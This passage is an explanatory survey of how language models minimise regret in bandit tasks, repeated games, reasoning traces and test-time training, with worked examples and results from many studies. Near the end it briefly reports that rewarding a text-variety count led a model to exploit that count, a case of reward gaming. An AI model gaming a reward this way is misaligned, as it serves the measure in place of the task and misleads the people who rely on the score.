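With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had the highest median reward in this table, but it abandoned the best button in half of its runs. In the other runs it found the best button quickly and stayed with it, and 100 rounds were too few for the reward lost in the failed runs to show in the median. If half of all runs never return to the best button, the average regret across runs grows by at least 0.1 per round. In runs of 500 rounds, more than 60% failed in this way and GPT-4's rewards fell well behind.

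Only GPT-4 avoided failure on this problem, and only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, gave each button's average and number of presses, and told it to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it abandoned the best button 3% of the time with this prompt, compared with 12% when the prompt listed the raw history instead. Two other GPT-4 settings avoided abandoning the best button but kept pressing all five about equally often. A policy that presses all five equally often forever has a regret of 0.16 per round.

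The summary helped here but hurt in Park and colleagues' patterned sequence. Averages and counts contain everything a learner needs when each button's payoff probability is fixed, but they don't show an alternating pattern. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also warn that someone has to design the summary, which could be hard with many options or situations.

### Greedy choices and correct reasoning

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why such failures happen, using Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. In bandits with ten options and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65% of the options on average, even when they reasoned before choosing. Without reasoning, all three models tried about 25%. A player choosing at random would try almost all ten. If the best option is equally likely to be any of the ten, a model that tries 65% of them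 misses the best one in about a third of runs.

The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if that action's rewards had been low. When one action appeared many times, the smallest model chose it 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this copying comes from pre-training, which trains a model to continue the patterns already in a text. The largest model mostly avoided copying but was still greedy.

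The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but they still chose the greedy action in 64% of those cases, so poor reasoning does not explain most of the greedy choices. Leela's chess puzzles showed a similar gap between having the right answer and acting on it. A researcher who read only the reasoning would overestimate how well these models explore.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and choices. As in RL², the training credited each choice with the later rewards in the run, which encourages exploration. After training, the models explored more and acted on their reasoning more often, but their exploration remained suboptimal.

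Larger models do not always have lower regret. *TextBandit* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B generally had lower regret than Qwen3-8B, and suggests that the larger model overthinks.

### Options with misleading names

The names of the options may affect a language model's choices, although they don't affect a bandit algorithm's. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice among options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The options' names matched their rewards in one version, were swapped between the best and worst options in another, and were random strings in a third. The table shows final regret when the options were farm fields called "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". A value of 0 means the model always chose the best field, and 1 means it always chose the worst.

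| Chooser | Helpful names | Random strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rewards in these runs had no random variation, so trying each field once would have revealed the best one. With helpful names, Qwen and OLMo beat UCB because they picked the right field without exploring. Low regret in that version is poor evidence that a model learns from its rewards. With misleading names, they stayed with a bad field because they again did not explore. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo's regret reached 1.00, which means it chose the worst option in every round.

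Gemini was much less sensitive to these names and usually matched UCB. However, its regret rose to 0.56 in the clothing version when the misleading names were based on general knowledge about which clothes suit a person or climate. Following such knowledge is often reasonable, since names outside an experiment usually mean something, but Gemini was slow to adjust when the rewards contradicted it.

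Austin and colleagues also lowered every average reward by 100, to −25, −50 and −75. This does not affect UCB's choices, because the order of the options and the gaps between them stay the same. But the language models explored much more, and the names influenced them less. The models seem to treat a reward of 25 as good enough to stay with and a negative reward as a reason to look for something better.

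### Reasoning models and frontier agents

Newer models that reason at length may combine evidence better than the models in the 2024 experiments. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four buttons. One turns red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Only the final answer counts, so the task doesn't measure regret, but it separates choosing what to sample from drawing the right conclusion from the results, and a bandit player needs both skills.

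The best possible strategy identifies the right button in 67.8% of games. Humans and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both did so in about 61%. Across eight models, more reasoning reduced the loss in success rate from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as humans, but every model sampled worse than humans did. If this pattern extends to bandits, longer reasoning will help a model interpret its losses more than it helps the model explore.

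*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in frontier agents, including Fable 5, on the much larger task of improving a small language model by further training. The agents carried out their plans reliably, but each settled on its usual strategy before it had any experimental results and rarely reconsidered. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers copied one run partway through and switched the copy to a different strategy. These copies showed that a better strategy was available. The comparison resembles regret, but the researchers chose the alternative, so it does not show how far the agents fell short of the best possible strategy.

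There seem to be no published regret measurements for the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GPT-4's failures in 2024 are therefore weak evidence about those models. High scores on mathematics or coding would not show that these models have low regret, because a model can do very well on tasks with one correct answer and still commit to an option too early when it has to learn from its own choices.

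### Fine-tuning for lower regret

Training a language model on good decisions can improve its own. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, fine-tuned a language model on records of optimal play in many randomly generated problems. The weights then stayed fixed, and for each new problem the model saw a few examples of optimal play in its prompt before acting. In long problems, fine-tuning roughly halved the reward the model lost relative to the optimal policy. This is useful if expert examples are available, as they might be in medicine. However, the model learned about each new problem partly from an expert's choices, which is easier than learning only from its own losses.

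Zhang and colleagues also analysed a single attention layer that estimates the value of each action from examples. They bound its error by two terms, one that shrinks as the prompt contains more examples and one that depends on how much data each training problem contained and does not change with prompt length. If the second error leads to a wrong choice, a frozen model could repeat that choice indefinitely.

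Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, used regret itself to select the training examples. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Give the model a decision problem and let it play several times, writing out its reasoning if it can.
2. Compute the regret of every attempt. The trainer knows all the rewards, including those the model did not see.
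3. Keep the attempts with the lowest regret, and repeat for many problems.
4. Fine-tune the model to imitate the reasoning and choices in those attempts.

Unlike the regret-loss described earlier, this method does not need gradients of the regret, so it works with models that write ordinary text. It also needs no expert algorithm to copy. A possible weakness is that low regret can come from luck. In a bandit, an attempt that happens to pick the best option first and never explores has zero regret, so it beats every attempt that explores. Imitating such attempts could teach a model to commit to an option early.

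Before turning to language models, the researchers tried the method on small transformers that take and produce numbers. They trained these networks on runs of 25 rounds and tested them on runs of 100. The table shows how fast regret grew per round in three of the tests. The adaptive rewards responded to the network's favoured action, much as in the 2024 experiment.

| Rule | Adaptive rewards, full feedback | Random yes-or-no rewards, full feedback | Random rewards, bandit feedback |
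|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 3.33 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| Trained network | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Follow-the-leader or greedy | 6.67 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| No-regret rule or UCB | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The improvement on adaptive rewards is impressive because the training did not include them. Training helped much less on random yes-or-no rewards. In the bandit, the trained network's regret grew slightly faster than the greedy rule's, but the network was less likely to have abandoned the best option by the end of the run, which eases the worry about lucky attempts. A test on noisy alternating rewards was less informative, because even follow-the-leader's regret hardly grew.

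The method also improved the decisions of Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, and the improvements carried over to different numbers of rounds and options and to new descriptions of the problem. For a simplified attention layer with random rewards, this kind of imitation provably leads to follow-the-regularized-leader, but there is no such proof for the language models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) found that few papers combining language models and bandits offer strong regret guarantees, especially when payoffs change or an adversary chooses them.

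### Repeated games

In a repeated game, each player's losses depend on what the others do. Park and colleagues' 2024 study also had language models play six standard two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and 100 random games with three or four players. The models never saw the full payoff table, but after each round they learned what each of their own actions would have earned against the others' choices. Their regret was sublinear in most cases by the two tests, and often lower than that of the no-regret rules. But the opponents were other language models pursuing their own rewards, so they tested a model much less severely than an adversary that sees its choice and then makes it lose.

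Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that reasoning agents will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game without extra training. In Kang's model, an agent keeps a set of beliefs about its opponents' strategies. It draws one possibility from those beliefs and plays a best response to it. As the beliefs become more accurate, the responses become nearly optimal. The proof makes these assumptions:

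- The game continues forever, and every player sees all past actions.
- Agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- Each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the way its opponents will actually play, a condition called a grain of truth.
- The game does not belong to a class called MM\*.

The excluded class, MM\*, contains the games in which every player can secure a higher score by replying than by committing to a single move. Rock-paper-scissors is in this class because a player who knows the opponent's mix of moves can always average at least zero, but a player who commits to a single move scores −1 if the opponent replies with the move that beats it. The prisoner's dilemma is not in this class, because defecting is the best choice in both cases.

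If the assumptions hold, the conclusion is stronger in one way than low ordinary regret, because an equilibrium of a repeated game, like policy regret, accounts for how opponents would react to a change of strategy. But the assumptions exclude much of what makes no-regret a demanding standard. A no-regret rule works without correct beliefs about the opponent, and it works in rock-paper-scissors.

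It is also uncertain whether language models meet the conditions. Kang cites work suggesting that they learn from prompts in a roughly Bayesian way and choose by sampling, but GPT-4's failure on adaptive losses shows that a model can have trouble when its opponent reacts. In Kang's experiments, Qwen 3.5-27B played five games against copies of itself. The experiments compared the plain model, a version that predicted the opponent's next move before acting, and a version that sampled a guess about the opponent's whole strategy and planned against it. The results matched the theory's prediction that looking one move ahead is often enough to reach an equilibrium of a single round, but that sustaining cooperation requires planning. Kang supplied the planning procedure, so its success is evidence about the model and procedure together.

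### Rule, pattern or prior

Low regret in these experiments has at least three possible explanations. The model could be running something like Hedge, it could have recognized a pattern in the losses, or it could have started with a preference that happened to be right. Each explanation predicts a different response to changes in the experiment.

| Change | Rule like Hedge | Recognized pattern | Prior preference |
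|---|---|---|---|
| Give the options misleading names | No effect | No effect | Regret rises |
| Shuffle the past rounds before each choice | No effect | Regret rises if the losses had a pattern | No effect |
| Charge the favoured action in every round | Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ | Linear regret | Linear regret |

GPT-4's results in 2024 look most like pattern recognition, since its regret rose when the prompt left out the order of the losses and when noise obscured the alternation. For Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, much of the low regret with helpful names came from prior preferences. Low regret still has value under either explanation. A model that correctly predicts an alternating loss does far better than Hedge, which can only try to match the best fixed action, but only while the pattern continues.

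A model that reacts to shuffling may still be following a good learning rule, because some good rules give recent losses more weight. A researcher could check for Hedge more precisely by showing a model many histories and recording the probability it gives each action. Under Hedge, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their total losses, and equal increases in that difference multiply the odds by the same factor. If a difference of 10 makes the action with the lower loss twice as likely as the other, a difference of 20 should make it four times as likely, and a difference of 30 eight times.

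The adaptive test is the hardest to pass for the wrong reason, because it leaves no stable pattern to exploit and penalizes any fixed preference. It also needs only two actions and a few hundred queries. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would be a good model to test this way. In the experiment with misleading names, it mostly ignored the names and often matched UCB, but the rewards did not adapt to its choices.

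## Planning and regret within a reasoning trace

In a bandit experiment, a model makes one choice per round and then receives a reward. A reasoning model can make many choices before it answers a single problem. Its reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and at almost any point it can continue with its current approach, check it or try another. Researchers have applied regret to these choices, although the model usually gets feedback on whether they were right only after the trace ends, if at all.

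### Attempts, checks and backtracks

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide a trace into blocks, which they call episodes. One of their training examples asks for the conjugate of the complex number $(1+i)(3i)+2$, which is the same number with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. The trace has three blocks:

1. An attempt loses the term $3i$ and gives the answer $-1$.
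2. A check notes that something seems off and goes back to an earlier step.
3. A new attempt from that step gives the correct answer, $-1-3i$.

Most traces do not have such clear boundaries. For these, Qu and colleagues start a new block wherever a step begins with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and they require at least three steps per block. This rule is easy to apply but crude, because a model may write "Wait" and continue with the same approach, or change its approach without using such a phrase. The number of blocks, and any total over them, therefore depends partly on writing style. When Qu and colleagues compare different models, they count tokens instead.

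### Regret over blocks

To score an unfinished trace, the experimenter stops it after a block, adds a sentence saying that time is up, and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. Repeating this several times gives an estimate of $p_j$, the chance of a correct answer after block $j$. Let $p_j^*$ be the same chance for the best policy that fine-tuning could produce from the same base model, given $j$ blocks. The cumulative regret over $k$ blocks is

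$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(p_j^*-p_j\big)\right],$$

where the average is over the traces that the model might write.

Regret within a reasoning trace accrues while the model's weights stay fixed, so it differs from training regret. Researchers average it over a set of problems, as in Bayesian regret, and no adversary chooses the losses in response to the model. The comparator is a whole policy, whose chance of success can rise from block to block, rather than one fixed action.

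In *Reasoning without Regret*, Chitra (2025) proves a dynamic regret bound of order $\log T$, under certain assumptions about the rewards, for a procedure that turns rewards for final answers into rewards for single steps. This regret is measured over the $T$ rounds of the procedure, so the bound does not limit the regret of a trained model over the blocks of one trace.

The table compares two invented traces on the same problem. One improves steadily, and the other wastes two blocks before a late breakthrough.

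| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator's chance of success | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.85 |
| Steady trace | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Late trace | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Regret of the steady trace | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Regret of the late trace | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.85 |

Both traces end with a 0.6 chance of success, so they earn the same average reward for the final answer. But if a token limit is equally likely to cut the model off after any of the four blocks, the steady trace leads to a correct answer 45% of the time and the late trace 25% of the time.

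In real experiments the comparator's row is missing, because nobody knows the best policy fine-tuning could produce. Researchers can still rank traces on the same problem. The late trace has 0.8 more regret than the steady one whatever the comparator is, since each trace's total is subtracted from the same comparator total. But without the comparator, researchers can't tell whether regret has stopped growing. If the model and the comparator keep their block 4 values, each further block adds 0.25 to the regret. If 0.6 is the best any policy could reach, further blocks add nothing.

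Researchers must therefore infer regret from how accuracy changes along the trace, or choose a substitute for the comparator. In later tests, Qu and colleagues use a policy with perfect accuracy from the start as the substitute. The regrets in the example then become 2.2 and 3.0, or 0.55 and 0.75 per block. With this comparator, regret per block is the average chance of a wrong answer over all the stopping points.

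### Long traces in a DeepSeek model

Qu and colleagues used this method to study DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They chose 40 medium-difficulty problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics, and all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model wrote four traces per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long. The researchers stopped the traces at regular intervals and had the model answer immediately, eight times at each stop.

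In Omni-MATH traces with 6 to 10 blocks, accuracy kept rising as the model wrote more. In traces with 41 to 45 blocks, further blocks often did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. On these long traces, it worked better to stop the model after fewer blocks, draw several immediate answers and take the most common one. A related model that answered without extended reasoning, but had several tries at each problem, also did better than the long traces.

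The difference between short and long traces is weak evidence by itself, because a model tends to write more when a problem is hard. The majority vote is more informative, since it starts from the same partial traces and needs no outside knowledge. The model could have used its remaining tokens to do something equivalent, such as solving the problem several times and comparing the results. However, a vote is usually more accurate than a single answer from the same text, so the vote's success does not show that the later blocks made the answers less accurate.

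Qu and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer. The evidence is indirect, because the model they tested learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with such rewards.

### The progress bonus

Their remedy, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, adds a bonus for progress to the reward for a correct final answer. The progress of a block is the change in the chance of success, $p_j-p_{j-1}$, where $p_0$ is the chance before any reasoning. If $p_0=0.1$, the four blocks of the steady trace make progress of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Those of the late trace make progress of 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.5. Both add up to 0.5, and this is no accident, because the intermediate terms always cancel:

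$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j-p_{j-1})=p_k-p_0.$$

Adding up progress along one trace therefore gives only its final chance of success minus its initial one. A model cannot change $p_0$ by reasoning, so a bonus for total progress favours the same traces as a reward for the final answer. Regret also depends on when the progress happens. The successes in its formula add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j=kp_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}(k-j+1)(p_j-p_{j-1}).$$

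With four blocks, progress in block 1 counts four times because it improves the answer at every stopping point, while progress in block 4 counts once. Total progress weights all four blocks equally.

Giving each block credit only for its own progress partly restores the difference between the steady and late traces. The second block of the steady trace would receive 0.2, while the second block of the late trace would receive −0.1, even though that trace later succeeds. If each block were instead credited with all the rewards that follow it, as is normal in reinforcement learning, block $j$ would receive $p_k-p_{j-1}$, and training would again favour whatever leads to a good final answer.

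However, credit for immediate progress is short-sighted. The second block of the late trace may have made the breakthrough possible by ruling out a tempting but wrong method, in which case penalizing it would discourage useful exploration. The objective still includes the reward for the final answer, but this only partly offsets the problem.

The objective also uses an older version of the model to write the text before each block, and the current version writes only the block itself. The current version can't change the earlier text, so it can raise the bonus only by continuing that text with a better block. The terms no longer belong to one continuous trace, so they generally do not cancel.

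The procedure Qu and colleagues actually ran is coarser. In its reinforcement learning version, the older model writes a trace up to a randomly chosen block. In half the samples it then stops and answers, and in the other half it keeps reasoning. Training compares the rewards within this group, so it reinforces further reasoning only if that earns more reward on average than stopping. If both succeed 60% of the time, continuing earns no extra reward.

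This can teach a model when to stop, but Qu and colleagues add the bonus once, at the end of the trace, rather than block by block. In any one sample, the wasted blocks of a trace that succeeds late therefore also get credit for its success. They acknowledge that a single bonus also makes the gradient estimates much noisier.

Another version of the method uses imitation. It cuts each trace at the point where the chance of success is highest, keeps the shortened trace if a correct answer follows, and fine-tunes the model on the traces it kept. The steady trace would lose its fourth block, which did not raise the chance of success.

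### Gains in accuracy and tokens

Qu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models, each with 1.5 billion weights, and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems, with 20 answers per problem. They compared the progress bonus with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the final answer. For one model, they also compared it with a penalty on long traces. The table shows average accuracy and the change from the starting model in percentage points.

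| Further training | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Reward for the final answer | 55.0% (+0.5) | 46.0% (+1.1) |
| Penalty on length | 50.8% (−3.7) | not tested |
| Progress bonus | 55.9% (+1.4) | 47.1% (+2.2) |

The paper describes the improvement as two to three times that of ordinary training. The ratios are right, but the gains are small. The progress bonus beat the standard method by only 0.9 and 1.1 points. On the 2024 AIME, its lead with DeepScaleR was 2.7 points, which is less than one of the 30 problems. Both models had already had extensive reasoning training, so large gains were unlikely.

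The token savings are more impressive. After training with the progress bonus, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B needed about a fifth as many tokens as before to reach the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME. With ordinary training, it needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as with the bonus. However, the method uses more computation in training because it samples extra answers from partial traces. Qu and colleagues did not compare total computation.

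The trained models also had the lowest regret per token on the 2025 AIME, measured against perfect accuracy. They still did when the researchers added words such as "Wait" to make them reason beyond their training limit of 16,384 tokens. But an early lead in accuracy keeps cumulative regret lower for a long time. In a separate test, DeepScaleR with the progress bonus started with higher accuracy than the alternatives and then gained about as much from extra tokens as they did. Its lower regret at long lengths is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to use those lengths better.

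### Planning without feedback

Planning means working out consequences from what a system already knows, while learning from feedback means changing later choices in response to a new loss or reward from the environment. A closed trace, where a model reasons without tools, contains only planning. The model can write that its last step was wrong, but it bases that judgment on its own weights and the text in its context. The experimenter can compute $p_j$ by comparing answers with a key, but the model has no access to the key. The Sokoban network did similar planning in its activations when it improved its plan while standing still.

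Planning can still raise the chance of success, because working out what follows from known facts takes time. But the model receives no losses during the trace that a rule like Hedge could use, so it has to rely on its own checks. These checks help only if checking is easier for the model than solving.

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, show why with a simple probability model. Suppose attempts are independent and each fails with probability $p$. If the language model recognizes a correct answer whenever it finds one, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $p^k$. With $p=0.8$, ten attempts raise the chance of success from 20% to 89%. If the language model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, it has to pick one blindly, and its chance stays at 20%.

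Even a fairly good check can limit how often the model succeeds. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, and the model accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of ending the search correctly and an 8% chance of ending it wrongly, so the model succeeds at most $0.20/0.28$, or about 71%, of the time. More tokens cannot raise this limit, but a unit test that rejected the wrongly accepted answers could.

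Setlur and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama 3.2-3B on two tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. The other task was multiplying long numbers, and the model was not good at checking its own work. On Countdown, the model kept improving as its traces grew to 8 to 16 times the length allowed in training. On multiplication, using 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2%. After the researchers taught the model to verify multiplications, longer traces helped there too.

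Tool use turns part of the trace into learning from feedback. A programming agent that rereads its code and suspects a mistake is planning, but when it runs a test that fails, it receives a loss from outside. The process then resembles a bandit experiment, although the agent can also reason about why the test failed. As with the support chatbot, low regret on the tests doesn't guarantee low regret on the user's real problem.

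### Final answers and cumulative regret

As in the slot-machine training runs, low cumulative regret and a good final result are different goals. Suppose one trace has a 0.5 chance of success after each of four blocks, while another has chances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The first has 0.8 less cumulative regret, but the second is better for a mathematician who will wait until the model finishes, because it is much more likely to end with a correct answer. Cumulative regret is the better measure if the model may have to stop at any time, or if each intermediate answer has consequences.

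*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent mainly for its final performance, in settings with real feedback. The agent, Qwen3-4B, made three attempts at the same task, such as finding a product in a simulated web shop. After an attempt, it wrote a reflection on its mistakes, and this reflection stayed in its context for the next attempt. Its weights did not change between attempts.

The reward for each attempt was its improvement over the previous one. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the reward of the final attempt, because the intermediate terms cancel as they do for the progress bonus. In this case the cancellation is intended, since it leaves the model free to use early attempts to gather information. (Training discounted later attempts by a factor of 0.6, so the objective was not purely the final result.)

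Yang and colleagues compared this with rewarding the total over all attempts, which is closer to minimizing cumulative regret. On household tasks the results were similar, 91.4% when rewarding improvement and 89.8% when rewarding the total. In the web shop, the model trained for improvement went from 66.4% on its first attempt to 100% by its fifth, while the model trained for the total improved by only about 0.8 points.

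These figures overstate how much the first model learned from feedback, because they count a task as solved if any attempt so far has solved it. If all the tasks were equally hard, five independent attempts with a 66.4% chance of success each would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time. Part of what the model learned may be to vary its attempts. That would still be useful, since a model that gains only 0.8 points from extra attempts must fail on almost the same tasks every time.

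### Training models to explore

A model can also learn to use long traces well when only its final answer is rewarded. Setlur and colleagues found that open reasoning models gained almost nothing on the 2025 AIME when their token limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to explore more within a trace, and its accuracy on that test rose from 35.5% to 43.8%. Its accuracy kept improving as the limit rose to 32,000 tokens, although it was trained with at most 16,000.

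Penalizing wrong answers was important to this result. When training makes a failed trace less likely, it also makes stopping at that point less likely. Some of that probability moves to continuing, for example with another check. If the model is good at checking, the longer traces succeed more often, and training reinforces them. Imitating only successful traces doesn't create this pressure to continue.

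The limit on trace length also mattered. A limit of 4,000 tokens penalized traces that would have succeeded later, so the model learned to commit early. Starting with a limit of 16,000 made the gradient estimates too noisy. Setlur and colleagues therefore trained first on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on harder problems with 16,000.

Qu and colleagues had noticed a related pattern in DeepScaleR, whose developers also raised the token limit from 8,000 to 16,000 during training. The model saved at the end of the 8,000-token stage had lower regret per token at nearly every length tested. Staged limits may encourage steady progress without an explicit bonus.

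*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rewards length directly, but only when the answer is wrong. Each wrong trace has a target somewhat longer than the model's original response to that problem, and the reward drops by 0.1 for every 3,000 tokens the trace falls short. A separate penalty discourages heavy repetition, because models otherwise tend to reach the target by repeating themselves.

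This method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on five mathematics tests from 49.4% with standard reinforcement learning to 53.8%. On three tests of other subjects, the average rose from 66.1% to 67.6%. Wang and colleagues trained the model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and its accuracy kept rising when they let it write more. The accuracy of the standard models levelled off or fell when the researchers made them write beyond their usual length.

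Rewarding length and the progress bonus address different failures, though they seem to conflict. The progress bonus gives a model no reason to write blocks that add nothing, which helps when it already has a good answer and should stop. Rewarding length helps when the model's answer is wrong and it may need to try something else. Neither method guarantees that the extra text contains new ideas. Wang and colleagues measure variety by counting distinct ten-token sequences, but a model could score well by paraphrasing the same failed argument many times. They report that rewarding this count directly led the model to exploit it.

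### Wasted reasoning in newer models

Wang and colleagues showed in February 2026 that the problem persisted in small open models. As standard training lengthened the traces, repetition made up a growing share of the text. Qwen3-4B, which they tested, is newer than the DeepSeek model that Qu and colleagues examined but far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Agents that run their own experiments can waste effort in a similar way. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (October 2026) trains research agents to make better decisions about what to try next. According to a judge's ratings, the share of runs that kept trying minor variants of an unproductive idea fell from 33.5% to 18.8%, and the share with a test that could distinguish between competing ideas rose from 16.8% to 28.0%. Training targeted only the text in which the agents made research decisions, about a quarter of their output,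 so better decisions probably account for much of the change.

After training, nearly one run in five was still stuck on an unproductive idea. These agents received experimental results, so their persistence is closer to a failure to learn from losses than to a failure of planning. The ratings do not measure regret because they do not compare the agents with a better policy.

None of these studies stopped a 2026 flagship model's traces block by block, so they don't show whether such models still waste long traces. The behavior of the frontier agents that settled too early on a strategy for training other models suggests that flagship models might, but those agents failed at choosing which experiments to run, not at reasoning between them. Researchers could easily repeat Qu and colleagues' test on a newer model if its developer let them interrupt the reasoning and ask for an answer.

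## Test-time training

A reasoning model working through a problem changes only the text in its context. Test-time training also changes some of the model's weights while it is in use. According to *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), the core idea is that every input defines its own learning problem. For each input, the system updates some weights on a small training task before answering. The input arrives without the right answer, so the task usually has to come from the input itself, such as predicting each word of a document from the words before it.

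This removes one obstacle to the second claim, because the developer now deploys an update rule along with the weights. But the rule reduces one particular loss, and its changes are temporary. The main methods differ in which loss they reduce and how long the changes last.

| Method | What changes | Loss | When the change disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-weight layer | A matrix or small network inside a layer | Error in recalling a stored value | At the end of the text |
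| Next-token training | Some of the network's ordinary weights | Error in predicting the next token, or a substitute for it | At the end of the text or after the answer |
| Practice for one query | A small set of added weights | Error on practice examples | After the answer |
| Search on one problem | The weights that propose solutions | Low scores for proposed solutions | When work on the problem ends |

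Whether a fast-weight layer updates weights depends partly on the definition of "weights". Its matrix changes with every token, like the state of a recurrent network, while the weights that control those changes stay frozen.

### The delta rule

For each token, a fast-weight layer computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, both lists of numbers. The layer's matrix $M$ should return the value when multiplied by the key. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, give the example of a text that contains "Hakuna Matata". A layer that has stored "Matata" under the key "Hakuna" can supply it when "Hakuna" appears again.

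Half the squared recall error is

$$\ell_t(M)=\tfrac12\|Mk_t-v_t\|^2,$$

and its gradient is $(Mk_t-v_t)k_t^\top$. One step of online gradient descent with step size $\beta_t$ therefore gives

$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\beta_t\,(M_{t-1}k_t-v_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. A layer called DeltaNet applies it at every token and then outputs $M_tq_t$, where the query $q_t$ is a third list computed from the token.

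Suppose keys are pairs of numbers and values are single numbers, so $M$ is a row of two numbers. Let $M$ start at $(0,0)$, with $\beta=1$. The first key is $(1,0)$, with value 2. The matrix returns 0, which is 2 too low, so the update changes it to $(2,0)$. The second key is $(0.6,0.8)$, with value 0. The matrix returns 1.2, so the update subtracts $1.2\times(0.6,0.8)$ and leaves $(1.28,-0.96)$. The matrix now returns the correct value for the second key, but it returns 1.28 instead of 2 for the first, because the two keys are not orthogonal.

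Other layers treat the same two pairs differently.

| Layer | Matrix after both pairs | First value recalled (correct: 2) | Second value recalled (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $(2,\,0)$ | 2 | 1.2 |
| DeltaNet | $(1.28,\,-0.96)$ | 1.28 | 0 |
| Longhorn, exact rule | $(0.82,\,-0.24)$ | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| MesaNet, with a negligible penalty | $(2,\,-1.5)$ | 2 | 0 |

Linear attention adds $v_tk_t^\top$ to $M$ for every key-value pair. It computes every gradient at $M=0$, as in the earlier regression example, so it cannot correct for overlap between keys.

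Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, choose the new matrix by minimizing

$$\|M-M_{t-1}\|^2+\beta_t\|Mk_t-v_t\|^2.$$

The first term protects old memories and the second stores the new one. The solution is the delta rule with a step size of $\beta_t/(1+\beta_t\|k_t\|^2)$, which shrinks as the key gets longer. With $\beta=1$ and a key of length 2, the ordinary delta rule turns a recall error of 1 into −3, whereas Longhorn reduces it to 0.2. The layer that Liu and colleagues trained drops some terms of the update so that a chip can process many tokens at once. After training on texts of 2,048 tokens, it worked well on texts 16 times as long.

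Longhorn's rule, like DeltaNet's, considers only the latest pair. *MesaNet* instead finds the matrix that minimizes the total error on all pairs so far plus a penalty on large entries. It doesn't need to store the pairs, because it can compute this matrix from two running sums, of $v_tk_t^\top$ and $k_tk_t^\top$. It can learn a new pair after seeing it once, whereas DeltaNet may need several repetitions. However, it needs more computation, because the layer solves a system of equations for every query. In models with up to a billion weights, MesaNet predicted text better than the other recurrent models tested, but transformers were better at recalling details from the context.

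TTT layers, introduced in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, can replace the matrix with a small neural network. This lets them store more complicated relations between keys and values.

### Regret on recall error

The squared recall error is convex in $M$, so the regret bound for gradient descent covers the delta rule if the keys, values and matrix stay bounded and the step size is suitable. Regret is measured against the single matrix that would have recalled the whole sequence best. Without forgetting, MesaNet's rule is follow-the-regularized-leader. As with guessing the average of past numbers, its regret stays low if the recall errors stay bounded, because one more key-value pair hardly changes the solution to a large squared-error problem.

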